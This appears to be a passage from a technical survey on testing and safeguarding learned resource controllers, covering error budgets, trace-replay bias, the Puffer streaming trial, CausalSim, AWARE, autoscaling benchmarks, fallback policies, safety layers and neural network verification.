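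Developers often combine such measures into one score. Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini's 2019 autoscaler minimises a score that gives response targets a weight of 0.90, resources 0.09 and reconfigurations 0.01, so lower is better. When Khilji and colleagues ran it again, it changed the configuration about 1,500 times in each test window, compared with 56 times for a simple threshold rule. This difference hardly affects the score at the published weights. Raising the weight on reconfigurations to 0.30 increased the threshold rule's lead over the learned controller from 99 to 487 points. The threshold rule won with every set of weights tested, but an operator whose service suffers at every reconfiguration would want to see the reconfiguration counts as well as the combined score.

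### Error budgets

An availability objective also defines how much failure is acceptable. If a service must be available 99.9% of the time, the remaining 0.1% of a 30-day month is its error budget:

30 × 24 × 60 minutes × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

Operators commonly postpone risky changes when little of the budget is left.

Average latency is a poor measure of how much of the budget a controller uses. Suppose two controllers handle the same steady traffic, and the service counts as unavailable whenever responses take longer than one second.

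| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal response time | 100 ms | 90 ms |
| Outages in 30 days | None | One of 43.2 minutes, with responses taking about 10 seconds |
| Average response time | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| 99th percentile for the month | 100 ms | 90 ms |
| Error budget used | 0% | 100% |

Controller B uses its whole budget in one outage, but has the same average as A and a better 99th percentile, because the outage affects only one request in a thousand. Calculating the percentile every five minutes would reveal the outage. A reward like Reclaimer's can also hide the outage, because when α is 1, leaving an extra 0.14% of the cores unallocated would offset it completely.

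The result also depends on whether the operator counts minutes or requests, because controllers are most likely to fail during a surge in traffic. If traffic during B's outage is three times the monthly average, about 0.3% of the month's requests are too slow, which is three times what a 99.9% objective for requests allows. The budget also doesn't show how the failures are spread out. Thirty daily interruptions of 86 seconds use as much of the budget as B's single outage. Most users can wait 86 seconds but few will wait 43 minutes, so evaluators also need to know the longest outage and the recovery time.

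### From trace replay to live traffic

Trace replay is usually the cheapest test. It feeds a recording of past traffic or network speeds into a model of the component under study. A full simulator also uses equations to generate the rest of the system, so it can create conditions that nobody has recorded. A testbed runs real software on real machines, usually with artificial requests. Programs on a testbed compete for the same processors and memory. The public simulators that Khilji and colleagues examined leave out this competition, as well as very short bursts of traffic and irregular scheduling delays. Only a production test includes real users and the full variety of their requests and connections.

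Even with better recordings, replay is limited because the trace comes from a system that was running a different controller, whose actions helped shape the trace.

Streaming video shows how this happens. Suppose a service divides a video into two-second chunks and offers each chunk in several sizes. A larger chunk gives a better picture but takes longer to download, and the video stalls if the player's buffer of downloaded video runs out. Also suppose each download takes half a second to start, during which hardly any data arrives, and then runs at 8 megabits a second. The old controller requests 4-megabit chunks, which take one second each to download, so the trace records a speed of 4 megabits a second.

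An engineer now replays that trace to test a controller that requests chunks of 12 megabits. At the recorded speed, each chunk would take three seconds to download but provide only two seconds of video, so the replay predicts that the buffer will empty and the video will stall. On the real connection, each chunk would take 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 seconds, and the buffer would hold steady. If the old controller had requested large chunks, the recorded speed would be 6 megabits a second, and the replay would underestimate the download times of small chunks.

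Replaying a trace of response times is an unreliable way to test a new autoscaler, because the old allocation determined how long the queues were. A trace of incoming requests is more reliable, but the controller can also affect arrivals, since users reload slow pages and abandon services that keep failing. Off-policy evaluation in medicine has the same difficulty, because the recorded outcomes depend on the treatments patients were given.

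Replay can work well when the controller has little influence on what the trace records. *Virtual Machine Allocation with Lifetime Predictions* describes software that decides where to place customers' virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, using learned predictions of how long each will run. Its designers tested it in simulations based on real traces, and in production it achieved the efficiency gains they expected. Customers decide which machines to request and when to shut them down, and placement probably has little effect on either decision. The software doesn't use reinforcement learning, but the same reasoning would apply to a learned placement policy.

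### The Puffer experiment

Researchers at Stanford University compared bitrate controllers on real connections using Puffer, a free website they built to stream live television. The site randomly assigned a controller to each viewing session, and viewers did not know which one they had. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that ran for about eight months of 2019 and covered 637,189 video streams. The researchers measured the share of viewing time spent stalled, and assessed picture quality by comparing the compressed picture with the original.

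| Controller | How it chooses chunks | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | Simple rule based on the buffer | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| MPC-HM | Planning with a simple speed forecast | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | More cautious version of MPC-HM | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |
| Pensieve | Reinforcement learning in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| Fugu | Planning with a forecast learned on Puffer | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |

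In its developers' tests, Pensieve outperformed BBA and both planning methods in simulation and on a few real networks. On Puffer, its picture quality was worse than BBA's and it had no clear advantage in stalls. The comparison of picture quality is somewhat unfair to Pensieve, because it maximises bitrate and the researchers could not adapt it to their quality measure. They also retrained one of the existing algorithms on speeds recorded from Puffer's own viewers and got similar results, so unrepresentative training traces were not the whole problem.

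Fugu did best overall. It learns only to predict how long a chunk will take to arrive, which the system can check seconds later, and a conventional planning method then makes the decision. A preprint of *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) also describes a version of Fugu trained in a network emulator, which passes real video data through artificial connections that follow recorded speeds. That version did far worse with real viewers than every other controller. Pensieve stalled the least of all the controllers in the emulator, but the live trial did not reproduce that ranking.

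The trial also shows that a production test needs a lot of data. Only 4% of the streams stalled, so even with at least two and a half years of viewing for each controller, the 95% confidence interval for its stall rate extended 13% to 21% either side of the estimate. That is more than the gap between Pensieve and BBA, which is about 10%. Yan and colleagues calculate that a year of viewing per controller would not be enough to reliably detect a 20% improvement. Earlier papers had claimed gains of that size or smaller from experiments lasting hours or days.

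### Correcting the replay

Puffer's random assignment later made it possible to measure the bias in trace replay and to reduce it. Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, treat the recorded speed m as the joint result of the controller's action a and hidden network conditions u, such as the capacity of the slowest link:

m = F(a, u)

CausalSim keeps u fixed when the controller changes and calculates a new m, whereas ordinary replay keeps m fixed. Because u is unobserved, a neural network estimates it from the recorded action and speed. A second neural network then predicts from the estimate which controller was running. Puffer assigned controllers at random, so the true network conditions don't depend on the controller. Training therefore adjusts the estimates until the second neural network does no better than chance, while requiring that they still predict what happened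 in the recorded session.

Alomar and colleagues tested CausalSim by hiding one controller's data and predicting its stall rate from sessions under the other four. CausalSim's errors ranged from 2% to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for ordinary replay. A neural network that learned to predict the next buffer level without separating the hidden conditions had errors of 29% to 187%. The network was slightly more accurate than CausalSim in about 30% of buffer-level comparisons, mostly when the old and new controllers made similar choices and there was little bias to remove.

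They then tested a prediction on live traffic. A rule called BOLA1 had stalled 82% more than BBA on Puffer, and they suspected that its settings were the cause. They used CausalSim to search more than 150 variants of the two rules in two days and chose new settings for BOLA1. CausalSim predicted that BBA would stall 58% more than the retuned rule, while ordinary replay predicted that the retuned rule would stall 34% more than BBA. When they deployed the retuned rule on Puffer, BBA stalled 43% more, so an engineer relying on replay would have discarded the controller that stalled less.

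This was one deployment of one rule, and BOLA1 does not use reinforcement learning. CausalSim also ranked two controllers with similar stall rates in the wrong order. The method's main practical limitation is that it needs data from a randomised trial of several existing controllers, which many operators do not have. Veritas, a related method that another group released in August 2022, also infers the hidden network conditions but assumes engineers already know the function F. That assumption is reasonable where the physics of a connection is well understood but risky for a cluster of competing programs.

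The same approach may extend beyond video. In an artificial test with eight servers of different speeds, Alomar and colleagues used jobs recorded under one load balancer to predict response times under another. Replaying the recorded processing times would be inaccurate, because the other load balancer might send a job to a slower server, where it would take longer. CausalSim's median error was 27%, compared with 468% for a conventional neural network. An error of 27% could still lead to a wrong prediction about whether a service meets its latency objective.

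### AWARE and the gap between research and production

By 2023, several research groups had reported that learned autoscalers outperformed fixed rules. Qiu and colleagues, from the University of Illinois and IBM, examined what would stop a cloud operator from using a learned autoscaler. They measured the violations during learning and how much retraining a policy needed to recover from a change. The policy needed about 230 more episodes after a move to a different application, about 100 after a switch between heavy and light traffic, and about 70 after a change in the size of the files it handled.

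Their framework, AWARE, addresses both problems. Besides the monitor that restarts training, it has a second neural network that turns recent episodes into a compact description of the application. The policy receives this description as an extra input, so it can reuse what it learned from similar applications. Kubernetes, open-source software that many companies use to run services on clusters, has standard rule-based autoscalers. These control the application at first, while the policy learns from their records. The policy takes over once its average reward matches theirs.

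With a higher handover threshold, the rules stayed in control indefinitely because the policy could never reach the required reward from the rules' records alone. Performance suffered with a lower threshold because the policy took over too early.

Qiu and colleagues tested AWARE on 1,000 artificial applications, each assembled from 16 common types of cloud task, running on 11 machines. They used 800 applications for training and 200 to test how quickly the policy adapted. AWARE adapted 5.5 times as fast as a method that starts from an old policy's parameters. When workloads changed, it violated the service-level objective about a third as often as a policy without retraining.

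AWARE let the rules control the application at first, which reduced violations during training by a factor of 16.9 compared with unaided reinforcement learning. In the earlier five-node test, an unaided policy had broken the objective about 25 times as often as the rules, averaged over its first 400 episodes. Dividing 25 by 16.9 suggests that AWARE would still have had about one and a half times as many violations as the rules, but this estimate is rough because the two tests used different clusters and periods of training.

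The AWARE study ran artificial applications on real machines and sent them requests that replayed the pattern seen in Microsoft's cloud. It did not use customers' live traffic, although its full title refers to production cloud systems. The violation rates are therefore good evidence of how often learning by trial and error causes violations, but weaker evidence of how the finished system would behave in a commercial cloud.

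### How much depends on the rival controller

A learned controller can look good because the controller it is compared with performs poorly. Khilji and colleagues tested this possibility with three influential systems, having written down their predictions and statistical tests beforehand. They expected the learned controllers to lose more performance than conventional ones when measurements arrived late, workloads included more very large jobs, or small deliberate errors corrupted the learned controller's input. Seven of the nine predictions failed, which would seem to favour reinforcement learning.

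With measurements 10 seconds old, the threshold rule supplied with the 2019 autoscaler's simulator kept removing replicas after the remaining ones had become overloaded, because the readings still showed a light load. When the high readings arrived, the rule added too many replicas, and the cycle began again. The learned controller's cost was 965 units lower than the rule's.

Khilji and colleagues then replaced the threshold rule with a copy of the Kubernetes autoscaler, which ignores small deviations from its target and waits 300 seconds before removing replicas. With late measurements, the learned controller's advantage fell to 23 units. In the other three conditions, including normal operation, the Kubernetes rule outperformed the learned controller by 32 to 52 units. Across eight settings of the Kubernetes rule, the learned controller's advantage with late measurements never exceeded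 62 units and vanished at target utilisations of 60% or more.

Results were more favourable for Decima, a learned scheduler for data-processing jobs, which beat a stronger scheduling rule in all four conditions. But its developers had reported a 21% improvement over tuned rules on a 25-machine testbed, and the software they released cannot reproduce that comparison. The improvement over the best conventional scheduler included in the release was 3%. Decima's advantage under delay also depended on the length of the delay. It led by a wide margin at the delay the researchers had chosen as their main test, but at a quarter of that delay, a scheduler that divides the machines into fixed shares finished jobs sooner.

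These comparisons changed only the baseline, so they are strong evidence that a published advantage can depend on a weak baseline. However, they all took place in simulators, so they do not show how any of the controllers would perform on a busy commercial cluster.

### Workday's benchmark

*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares six common reinforcement learning algorithms with the basic Kubernetes rule. Three of the six researchers work for Workday, a business software vendor. The rule is part of free software, so the company had no obvious product to promote.

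The rule aims to keep processors 70% busy:

desired replicas = current replicas × utilisation / 70, rounded up

If two replicas are running at 90%, the formula gives 2.57, so the rule starts a third. The researchers chose 70% as a realistic production setting and did not search for the best target, so "calibrated" is a generous description. A lower target would keep more replicas running, which would cost more but probably prevent some violations.

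The researchers trained each learning algorithm five times on traffic that drifted randomly between 30 and 250 requests a minute. They then tested the policies, without retraining, for one simulated hour on that traffic and one hour on each of five other patterns. The table shows the results for PPO, the learned policy with the most stable ranking, and SAC, which had the fewest violations on traffic like its training data. Extra cost is measured relative to the rule.

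| Traffic | Rule: violations | PPO: violations | SAC: violations | PPO: extra cost | SAC: extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random drift (training pattern) | 10.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 13% | 28% |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41% | 64% |
| Regular cycle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36% | 60% |
| Steady rise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18% | 30% |
| Random bursts | 30.0 | 13.7 | 8.1 | 24% | 48% |
| Sudden threefold surge | 15.0 | 19.1 | 18.9 | 43% | 86% |

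The learned policies' extra replicas brought no benefit on the three predictable patterns outside training. The strongest evidence for reinforcement learning came from random bursts, where PPO cost 24% more but more than halved the violations. That would be worthwhile for a service that loses customers whenever it slows down. On the sudden surge, the rule had fewer violations than any learned policy, although the abstract claims an advantage for reinforcement learning similar to the one on random bursts. The differences on the surge are small compared with the variation between training runs.

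Another algorithm, DDPG, always ended up running a single replica. This cost at most half as much as the rule, so DDPG would rank first on cost alone, but it had by far the most violations on every pattern. Training had failed, because the reward penalized one violation as much as running 100 replicas for one step, and the policy could use at most ten. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the conversion of DDPG's continuous output into whole replicas and acknowledge that the short training may also have contributed. AWARE uses the same algorithm and learned to control both replicas and processor shares, so the benchmark is weak evidence against DDPG in general.

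The benchmark's absolute numbers also need caution. Zhang and colleagues define violations as a count of decision steps, of which an hour has 240, but they report as many as 989 violations for DDPG. The reported costs are far too low for the stated price of one cent per replica per step, but they rise in proportion to the number of replicas, so the percentages in the table should still be meaningful.

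A change in traffic is a fairly mild form of workload shift. Qiu and colleagues found much larger losses when the application itself changed. This benchmark does not test that, because its simulated application responded to load in the same way throughout. A fixed rule has an advantage under either kind of change because it does not rely on training data that can become outdated, although an operator may still need to adjust its target.

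### Trials in production

Large servers divide their processors and memory into groups, and a program runs more slowly when its memory is in a different group from its processor. *Virtual Machine NUMA Placement at Scale* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Catur, a policy trained by reinforcement learning to choose the group for each new virtual machine. On traces of 100 million virtual machines from a public cloud, Catur reduced the average severity of poor placements by 34% to 50% compared with existing rules. A policy with good average results can still go wrong in a live service.

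An earlier version had also beaten the rules on average but, like controller B, had a worse tail, with 44% more severe cases than the best rule. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a component that looks ahead and rejects risky placements. They also found that a policy trained on one month of data did worse on later traces, where up to a quarter of the situations were new to it. The share of poorly placed machines rose from 4.5% to 19%, so Catur keeps training as demand changes.

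In the 2019 preprint, however, Yan and colleagues found no detectable difference in August between a version of Fugu trained in February and one retrained every day. How often a controller needs retraining seems to depend on the setting, and an operator can find out how often by keeping an old version running on a small share of traffic.

The cloud provider has deployed Catur for early trials, but the reduction of 34% to 50% comes from replaying recorded requests. Replay is fairly trustworthy here, as it is for Azure's placement software, because customers' requests probably depend little on where inside a server their virtual machines run.

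Operators usually introduce a new controller in stages to limit the damage if it fails. They might give it 1% of requests, compare its results with those of the other 99%, and increase its share if it meets the objective. If the controller fails completely for an hour at the 1% stage, it uses 0.6 minutes of the service's 43.2-minute budget. The same failure with all the traffic would exceed the budget by nearly 17 minutes. Requests should be assigned randomly within each stage to keep the comparison fair. If an operator starts with the least demanding customers, the controller may look better than it is because its workload is easier.

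The early stages are useful for exposing large failures, but much less useful for confirming a modest improvement, as Puffer's wide confidence intervals show, or for revealing a rare outage.

Some controllers are also hard to test on a share of the traffic. A scheduler manages a whole cluster, so if the operator split the jobs between two schedulers, they would compete for the same machines. The operator can instead alternate between schedulers at random times, much as the VASSPR hospitals switched treatment strategies every month. The operator then has to ignore the first part of each period, because each scheduler inherits the other's queues.

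A small trial can also miss problems that appear only when many services use the same controller. The cluster can probably supply enough spare processors if 1% of services claim them during a surge, but if every service does so at once, the spare processors run out, and services that passed their individual trials can fail together.

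## Fallback rules and formal proofs for resource controllers

A learned controller can pass all its tests and still fail when live traffic puts it in an unfamiliar situation. Engineers can limit the damage with software that overrules the controller while the service is running. They can also try to prove, before deployment, that the controller will never make a particular mistake.

### Handing control to a fallback policy

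In the simplest runtime protection, software monitors the system's state and switches to a simple, trusted fallback policy when the system enters an unsafe region. It returns control to the learned policy once the system has recovered. AWARE also switches between rules and a learned policy, but based on average reward rather than the system's current state.

Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*, tried this design on a simulated load balancer that learns while it runs. For each request, the balancer picks one of ten servers and a timeout. If the server doesn't answer before the timeout, the balancer sends a copy of the request to another server. Copies help when one server is slow, but in heavy traffic they can overload every server.

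The system counts as unsafe when any server's queue reaches 100 requests. The fallback policy then sends each new request to the server with the shortest queue and makes no copies. It keeps control until every queue is empty. If it returned control at 99 requests and the learned policy was still making bad choices, the fallback would be triggered again almost immediately.

The learned policy is also penalized for the time the fallback is in control. Without this penalty, it would learn to fill a queue as fast as possible to trigger the fallback, which gets a better reward early in training than the policy's random choices. Mao and colleagues proved that, with an unlimited penalty, the protection doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the best policy never enters the unsafe region. A trigger set too low breaks that condition, since even a very good policy may sometimes let a queue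 grow.

In the experiment, Mao and colleagues changed the workload three times without warning, altering the mix of request sizes, doubling the request rate, and shuffling the servers' speeds. Each time, the learned policy soon overfilled a queue and the fallback took over. The longest queue stayed below 300 and response times below 100 milliseconds. In a separate test without the fallback, queues began to grow without limit within the first 1% of the experiment. With the fallback, the policy had time to adapt, and its response times were eventually 9.8% lower than the best fixed rule's on one workload and 11.5% lower on another.

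The learned policy can perform worse than the fallback, although Mao and colleagues write that it never does. The policy is in control until the trigger fires, and before then it can build a queue that the fallback would have avoided.

### A trigger that comes too late

Suppose a server completes 100 requests a second and no request may wait longer than two seconds, so the queue must never exceed 200. After a change in traffic, the learned policy starts sending the server 150 requests a second, and the queue grows by 50 a second. The monitor needs one second to read the queue and hand over control. The fallback then sends the server only 50 requests a second, because other servers have room for the rest.

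With a trigger at 100, the queue reaches the trigger after two seconds and 150 after three, when the fallback takes over. The queue is empty again three seconds later. A later trigger gives a higher peak:

| Trigger | Fallback takes over after | Longest queue | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 requests | 3.0 s | 150 | 1.5 s |
| 150 requests | 4.0 s | 200 | 2.0 s |
| 180 requests | 4.6 s | 230 | 2.3 s |

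In the last row, the service breaks its limit even though the monitor and the fallback both work as designed. The latest acceptable trigger is

trigger = limit − fastest growth × delay

which here is 200 − 50 × 1 = 150. Mao and colleagues call a state doomed if every available action carries some risk of leading to an unsafe state, either directly or through another doomed state. The trigger has to fire before the system reaches one.

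The formula depends on the fastest queue growth the engineer expects. If the learned policy sent the server 250 requests a second, the queue would grow by 150 a second. Even with the trigger at 100, the queue could then reach 250 requests, and the wait 2.5 seconds.

The fallback also fails to recover when total traffic exceeds the servers' combined capacity, because the shortest-queue rule only spreads the overload evenly and the queues keep growing. Mao and colleagues explicitly assume that there is enough capacity. An operator who expects such overloads needs a different fallback, such as one that rejects some requests.

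For some systems, engineers can prove that a fallback will trigger early enough. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a train that must stop before a given point. The shield lets a learned controller accelerate only if the train could accelerate until the next check and still brake in time. Suppose the train travels at 20 metres a second, can speed up or slow down by 1 metre per second every second, and has one second between checks. It needs 200 metres to stop if it brakes now, but 241 metres if it first accelerates for a second. With 210 metres left, a shield that checked only the current braking distance would allow the acceleration, and the train would overrun by 31 metres.

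The proof covers every speed and position, as long as the train moves as the equations describe. A similar proof for a queue would need a firm upper limit on how fast requests can arrive, which is much harder to justify for a public website than a limit on a train's acceleration.

### SOL's checks on data, model and outcomes

A monitor that reads only the queues cannot help if the readings are wrong, and it reacts only after a bad policy has begun to affect the service. *SOL* (Wang, Crankshaw and colleagues, 2022) therefore checks several parts of a learned controller separately. The researchers designed it for the small programs that manage each server in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Azure had 77 kinds of these programs, and the researchers judged that 35% of them could benefit from machine learning.

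SOL runs learning and acting as two separate loops, so that the controller can still act if the learning loop stalls. Wang and colleagues tested it on a controller that uses reinforcement learning to decide each second whether to run processors above their normal speed. Higher speeds help some programs but waste power on others. The controller has four checks:

- The data check discards processor readings outside the physically possible range.
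- The model check compares the reward at higher speeds with the reward expected at normal speed. If the average over the last ten decisions is too low, the controller ignores the policy and uses normal speed, apart from occasional random trials that let the policy recover.
- The timing check returns processors to normal speed if no fresh prediction arrives within five seconds.
- The outcome check measures how much useful work the processors are doing, whatever the policy predicts, and stops the speed increases if there is too little.

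The researchers then caused faults on purpose and measured the effect with and without the relevant check.

| Fault | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of processor readings are impossible values | Performance falls by 17% | No loss of performance |
| The policy always picks the highest speed | Power use rises by 268% | Power use rises by 18% |
| Predictions arrive 30 seconds late | Power use rises by 36% | Power use rises by 3% |

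The figures for the faulty policy come from a disk-limited program, which gains nothing from a faster processor. The same fault did no harm on a program that always benefits from higher processor speed, so an operator could have missed it until the workload changed.

A second controller decides which data to keep in fast memory and which to move to slower, cheaper memory. Its objective is to serve at least 80% of memory accesses from fast memory. Wang and colleagues tested it on a deliberately difficult workload that alternated between 150 seconds of activity and 80 seconds of rest. The controller met its objective 66% of the time without checks and 90% of the time with all of them.

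This experiment also shows why checking outcomes is not enough. When the model became inaccurate for a long stretch, the outcome check alone took several minutes to correct the problem, because it could respond only after too many accesses had gone to slow memory. The model check prevented that violation by rejecting the bad predictions at the start. Wang and colleagues call the outcome check a lagging indicator and use it as the last line of defence.

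These results are good evidence that the checks work against the faults they target. But the researchers chose the faults and ran the experiments on a single server, so the results do not show how often the checks would miss an unexpected fault in a large cloud. Meeting an objective 90% of the time on a hard workload is also far below the 99.9% that many services promise.

### Replacing an action with the nearest safe one

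A fallback policy takes over completely, even if the learned policy's choice was only slightly wrong. A safety layer instead replaces an unsafe action with the most similar one it predicts to be safe.

Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025), in *SafeSlice*, apply this to a mobile network's base station, which divides its radio bandwidth among video, voice calls and virtual-reality games. Every 100 milliseconds, a learned policy proposes a share for each service. A second model predicts the delay that users would experience. If the prediction exceeds a service's limit, the safety layer solves

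minimise ‖a′ − a‖² subject to predicted delay(a′) ≤ limit

where a is the proposed allocation, a′ is its replacement, and ‖a′ − a‖ is the distance between them.

Suppose the policy proposes 40% for video, 10% for voice and 30% for games, and the model predicts a delay of 13 milliseconds for the games, whose limit is 10. Two alternatives have acceptable predictions:

| Video, voice, games | Predicted delay for games | Distance from the proposal |
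|---|---|---|
| 40%, 10%, 40% | 9 ms | 10 |
| 30%, 10%, 50% | 5 ms | 22.4 |

The layer picks the first alternative. It tends to choose actions close to the limit because those usually require the smallest change, so small prediction errors matter a great deal. SafeSlice learned its delay model from simulated data, and the model's typical error (root-mean-square error) was 4.42 milliseconds on test data with delays between 0 and 50 milliseconds. With an error of that size, the true delay under the first alternative could be 13.4 milliseconds, in which case the layer would have approved a violation.

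An engineer could subtract a margin from the limit. With a margin of 4.42 milliseconds, the layer would choose the second alternative, which gives games half of the bandwidth. But the researchers also tested a limit of 5 milliseconds, and the same margin would reduce that to 0.58 milliseconds. The typical error may overstate the problem, since it covers the whole range of delays. The model could be more accurate near the limit than at 40 milliseconds, where precision hardly matters.

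In simulations with recorded traffic from virtual-reality games, SafeSlice reduced violations of the delay limit by up to 93.24% compared with other learned controllers. An ordinary reinforcement learning policy with the same reward but no safety layer exceeded the average delay limit in every group of tests. It also used the least bandwidth, so improving safety meant using more. SafeSlice had more violations when the limit was stricter than in training, which Nagib and colleagues suggest may be due to errors in the delay model.

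A large drop in violations is useful but does not guarantee safety. The model is least reliable in conditions unlike its training data, which is also where the policy most needs correction. The published algorithm also has no step for when the model predicts that every allocation is unsafe, so a real base station would need a fallback policy.

The layer can enforce a limit reliably when it checks known quantities instead of predictions. Zhang, Ye and Strbac, in *Energy-Efficient Task Scheduling for Data Centers*, test both approaches together in a simulated data centre. The scheduler can count free processors, so a shield excludes servers that have too few. Whether a task meets its deadline depends on later events, so for deadlines the scheduler relies on a learned estimate of future violations. With both mechanisms, energy cost was 1.07% above the best possible and the final deadline violation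 was 0.18, compared with 1.11 without them. The tolerance was 0.25, which corresponds to one 15-minute scheduling step.

The rule's printed formula for finding a suitable server has its inequality reversed, so it would select only servers that are too full. The results suggest that the software used the correct version.

### Proving a property over a range of inputs

All these protections act while the controller is running. Neural network verification instead examines the finished policy and tries to prove that its output stays within limits for every input in a stated range. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out that testing alone cannot rule out failures, because the policy may behave differently on an untested input.

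In congestion control, for example, a controller decides how much data a sender may have in transit before the receiver confirms its arrival. This amount is called the congestion window. If data is already queuing in the network, a larger window increases the delay. An engineer might therefore require that the controller not enlarge the window when the delay x, on a scale from 0 to 1, is between 0.7 and 1.

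Suppose the controller is a tiny network with two internal units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, 2x − 0.5)

change in window = h₁ − h₂

The verifier passes the whole range through the network instead of single values. For x between 0.7 and 1, h₁ lies between 0.7 and 1, and h₂ between 0.9 and 1.5. The lower bound on the output is therefore 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Since the upper bound is above zero, the verifier has not proved the property.

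The property is nevertheless true. The bound of 0.1 combines the highest h₁, which occurs at x = 1, with the lowest h₂, which occurs at x = 0.7, and no single input produces both. The verifier can reduce this error if it splits the range and checks each part:

| Delay | h₁ | h₂ | Change in window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 0.7 to 0.85 | 0.9 to 1.2 | −0.5 to −0.05 |
| 0.85 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 | 1.2 to 1.5 | −0.65 to −0.2 |

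Both upper bounds are below zero, which proves the property for every delay between 0.7 and 1. This method is sound but incomplete. Anything it proves is true of the network, but a failed proof may mean only that the bounds were too loose. Splitting helps but requires more computation, and the number of parts grows quickly when several inputs vary at once.

Other verifiers also search for a counterexample, a specific input that breaks the property. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) allowed 600 seconds for each question in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, a study of controllers for video streaming, wireless bandwidth and congestion. The answer is "safe" if the verifier proves that no violation exists, "unsafe" if it finds one, and "unknown" if time runs out.

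Earlier work on such controllers checked small regions around situations an engineer had picked. Zangooei and colleagues instead compare two copies of the same policy over the whole range of expected inputs. The second copy receives a slightly different input, and the verifier checks whether its action differs too much or in the wrong direction. For example, a video controller should not lower picture quality because the connection has become faster.

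They applied this to Pensieve, the streaming controller that lost its advantage with real viewers on Puffer. Pensieve chooses among six quality levels. One property requires that a small measurement error never change the choice by more than two levels. Twelve pairs of choices would break this rule, such as the highest level in one copy and the third-lowest in the other. The verifier checks each pair separately, and the property holds only if all 12 are impossible. A counterexample for any pair disproves the property. If the verifier finds no counterexample but returns "unknown" for at least one pair, the property remains unproved.

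This approach is practical because resource controllers are often small. Pensieve has 25 inputs, far fewer than a network that processes images. Zangooei and colleagues found counterexamples that checks at hand-picked points would probably miss. They also warn that a controller can satisfy these properties without being effective. A policy that always picked the lowest quality would satisfy both properties described here.

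### Canopy

When a proof fails, engineers can usually do little but retrain the controller and hope for a better result. In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) put the verifier inside the training process so that the controller learns to satisfy the property. They later renamed the method *Canopy* and described its central idea as "quantitative certification", because the verifier measures how close the controller is to a proof.

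Canopy builds on Orca, a congestion controller in which a conventional algorithm, TCP Cubic, proposes a window and a learned policy multiplies it by a factor between a quarter and four. Yang and colleagues trained separate versions for two kinds of property:

- The performance property forbids a larger window after consistently high delays (0.75 to 1) and a smaller one after consistently low delays (0 to 0.25).
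- The robustness property requires that an error of up to 5% in the measured delay changes the window by no more than 1%.

During training, the verifier calculates the range of possible outputs and scores the share of that range that the property allows. In the small example, the first range ran from −0.8 to 0.1, and the part at or below zero makes up 0.8/0.9, or 89%. The controller would score 0.89 instead of simply failing, and a small improvement would raise the score. Training then maximises

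(1 − λ) × ordinary reward + λ × verifier score

with λ set to 0.25. Yang and colleagues began with a constrained problem that required full proof, but this weighted sum allows a high ordinary reward to make up for an incomplete one.

The tests ran the controllers on emulated connections with 18 artificial and four recorded bandwidth patterns. At each step, the verifier divided the range of delays into 50 parts and tried to prove the property for each one.

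| Property | Steps with a full proof, Canopy | Comparison with Orca |
|---|---|---|
| No larger window after high delay | 50–66% | 2.2 to 3.6 times as many |
| No smaller window after low delay | 62–71% | 1.8 to 6.5 times as many |
| Little change under a 5% error | 44–70% | Orca: under 5% |

Canopy is therefore much easier to certify than Orca, but between about 30% and 56% of steps still had no full proof. Some of those steps may be safe, since the bounds are loose. The certificates also cover a narrower range of conditions than "all possible inputs" suggests, because the verifier varies only the delay and keeps throughput, packet loss and the other inputs at the values measured in that step. A proof at one step does not cover the same delays combined with a different rate of packet loss.

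With the performance property, Canopy's 95th percentile queuing delay was 7% to 38% lower than Orca's on connections with small buffers and 29% to 78% lower on those with large buffers. But on highly variable connections with large buffers, Canopy used 7.5% less of the available bandwidth. When the researchers added errors of up to 5% to the measured delay, Orca's bandwidth use fell by as much as 18%, while that of the Canopy version trained for robustness fell by at most 2%.

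During Orca's ordinary training, its verifier score fell as its reward rose, so the policy was improving on average while becoming harder to certify. Monitoring the reward alone would not have revealed this problem.

Verification slowed training from 29.6 rounds a second to 6.2 when the range of delays was split into five parts, and to 3.4 with ten parts. The slowdown mainly affects the developer, because the finished controller can run without the verifier.

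### What each protection guarantees

The three approaches protect against different failures, so the strength of a guarantee matters less than whether it covers the hazard in question.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback policy | The system returns to a safe state | Accurate measurements, an early enough trigger and enough capacity to recover | Lower performance while the fallback is in control |
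| Safety layer with a learned model | None, though violations may be much rarer | The model is accurate near the limit, and at least one safe action exists | Training data, a prediction before each action and often more resources |
| Neural network verification | The proved property holds for every input in the stated range | The property is the right one, and the range covers what happens in use | Long computation or slower training, with some properties left unproved |

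Verification gives the most exact guarantee, but it covers the controller's output, not the service that users receive. Even a complete proof that Canopy never enlarges the window at high delay would not limit the delay itself, because other senders could keep the connection full. A fallback policy addresses the outcome more directly, but its guarantee depends on the engineer's assumptions about traffic being correct.

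*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) warns that adding a monitor or a fallback does not by itself give a system a formal guarantee. It recommends reporting how often the protection intervenes, along with performance, violations and the extra computation required. In the earlier queue example, a policy that never adapted would build up a queue for three seconds, and the fallback would then need three seconds to clear it. The service would meet its two-second limit throughout, but the fallback would be in control half the time. An operator who saw only that there were no violations might wrongly credit the learned policy with meeting the limit.

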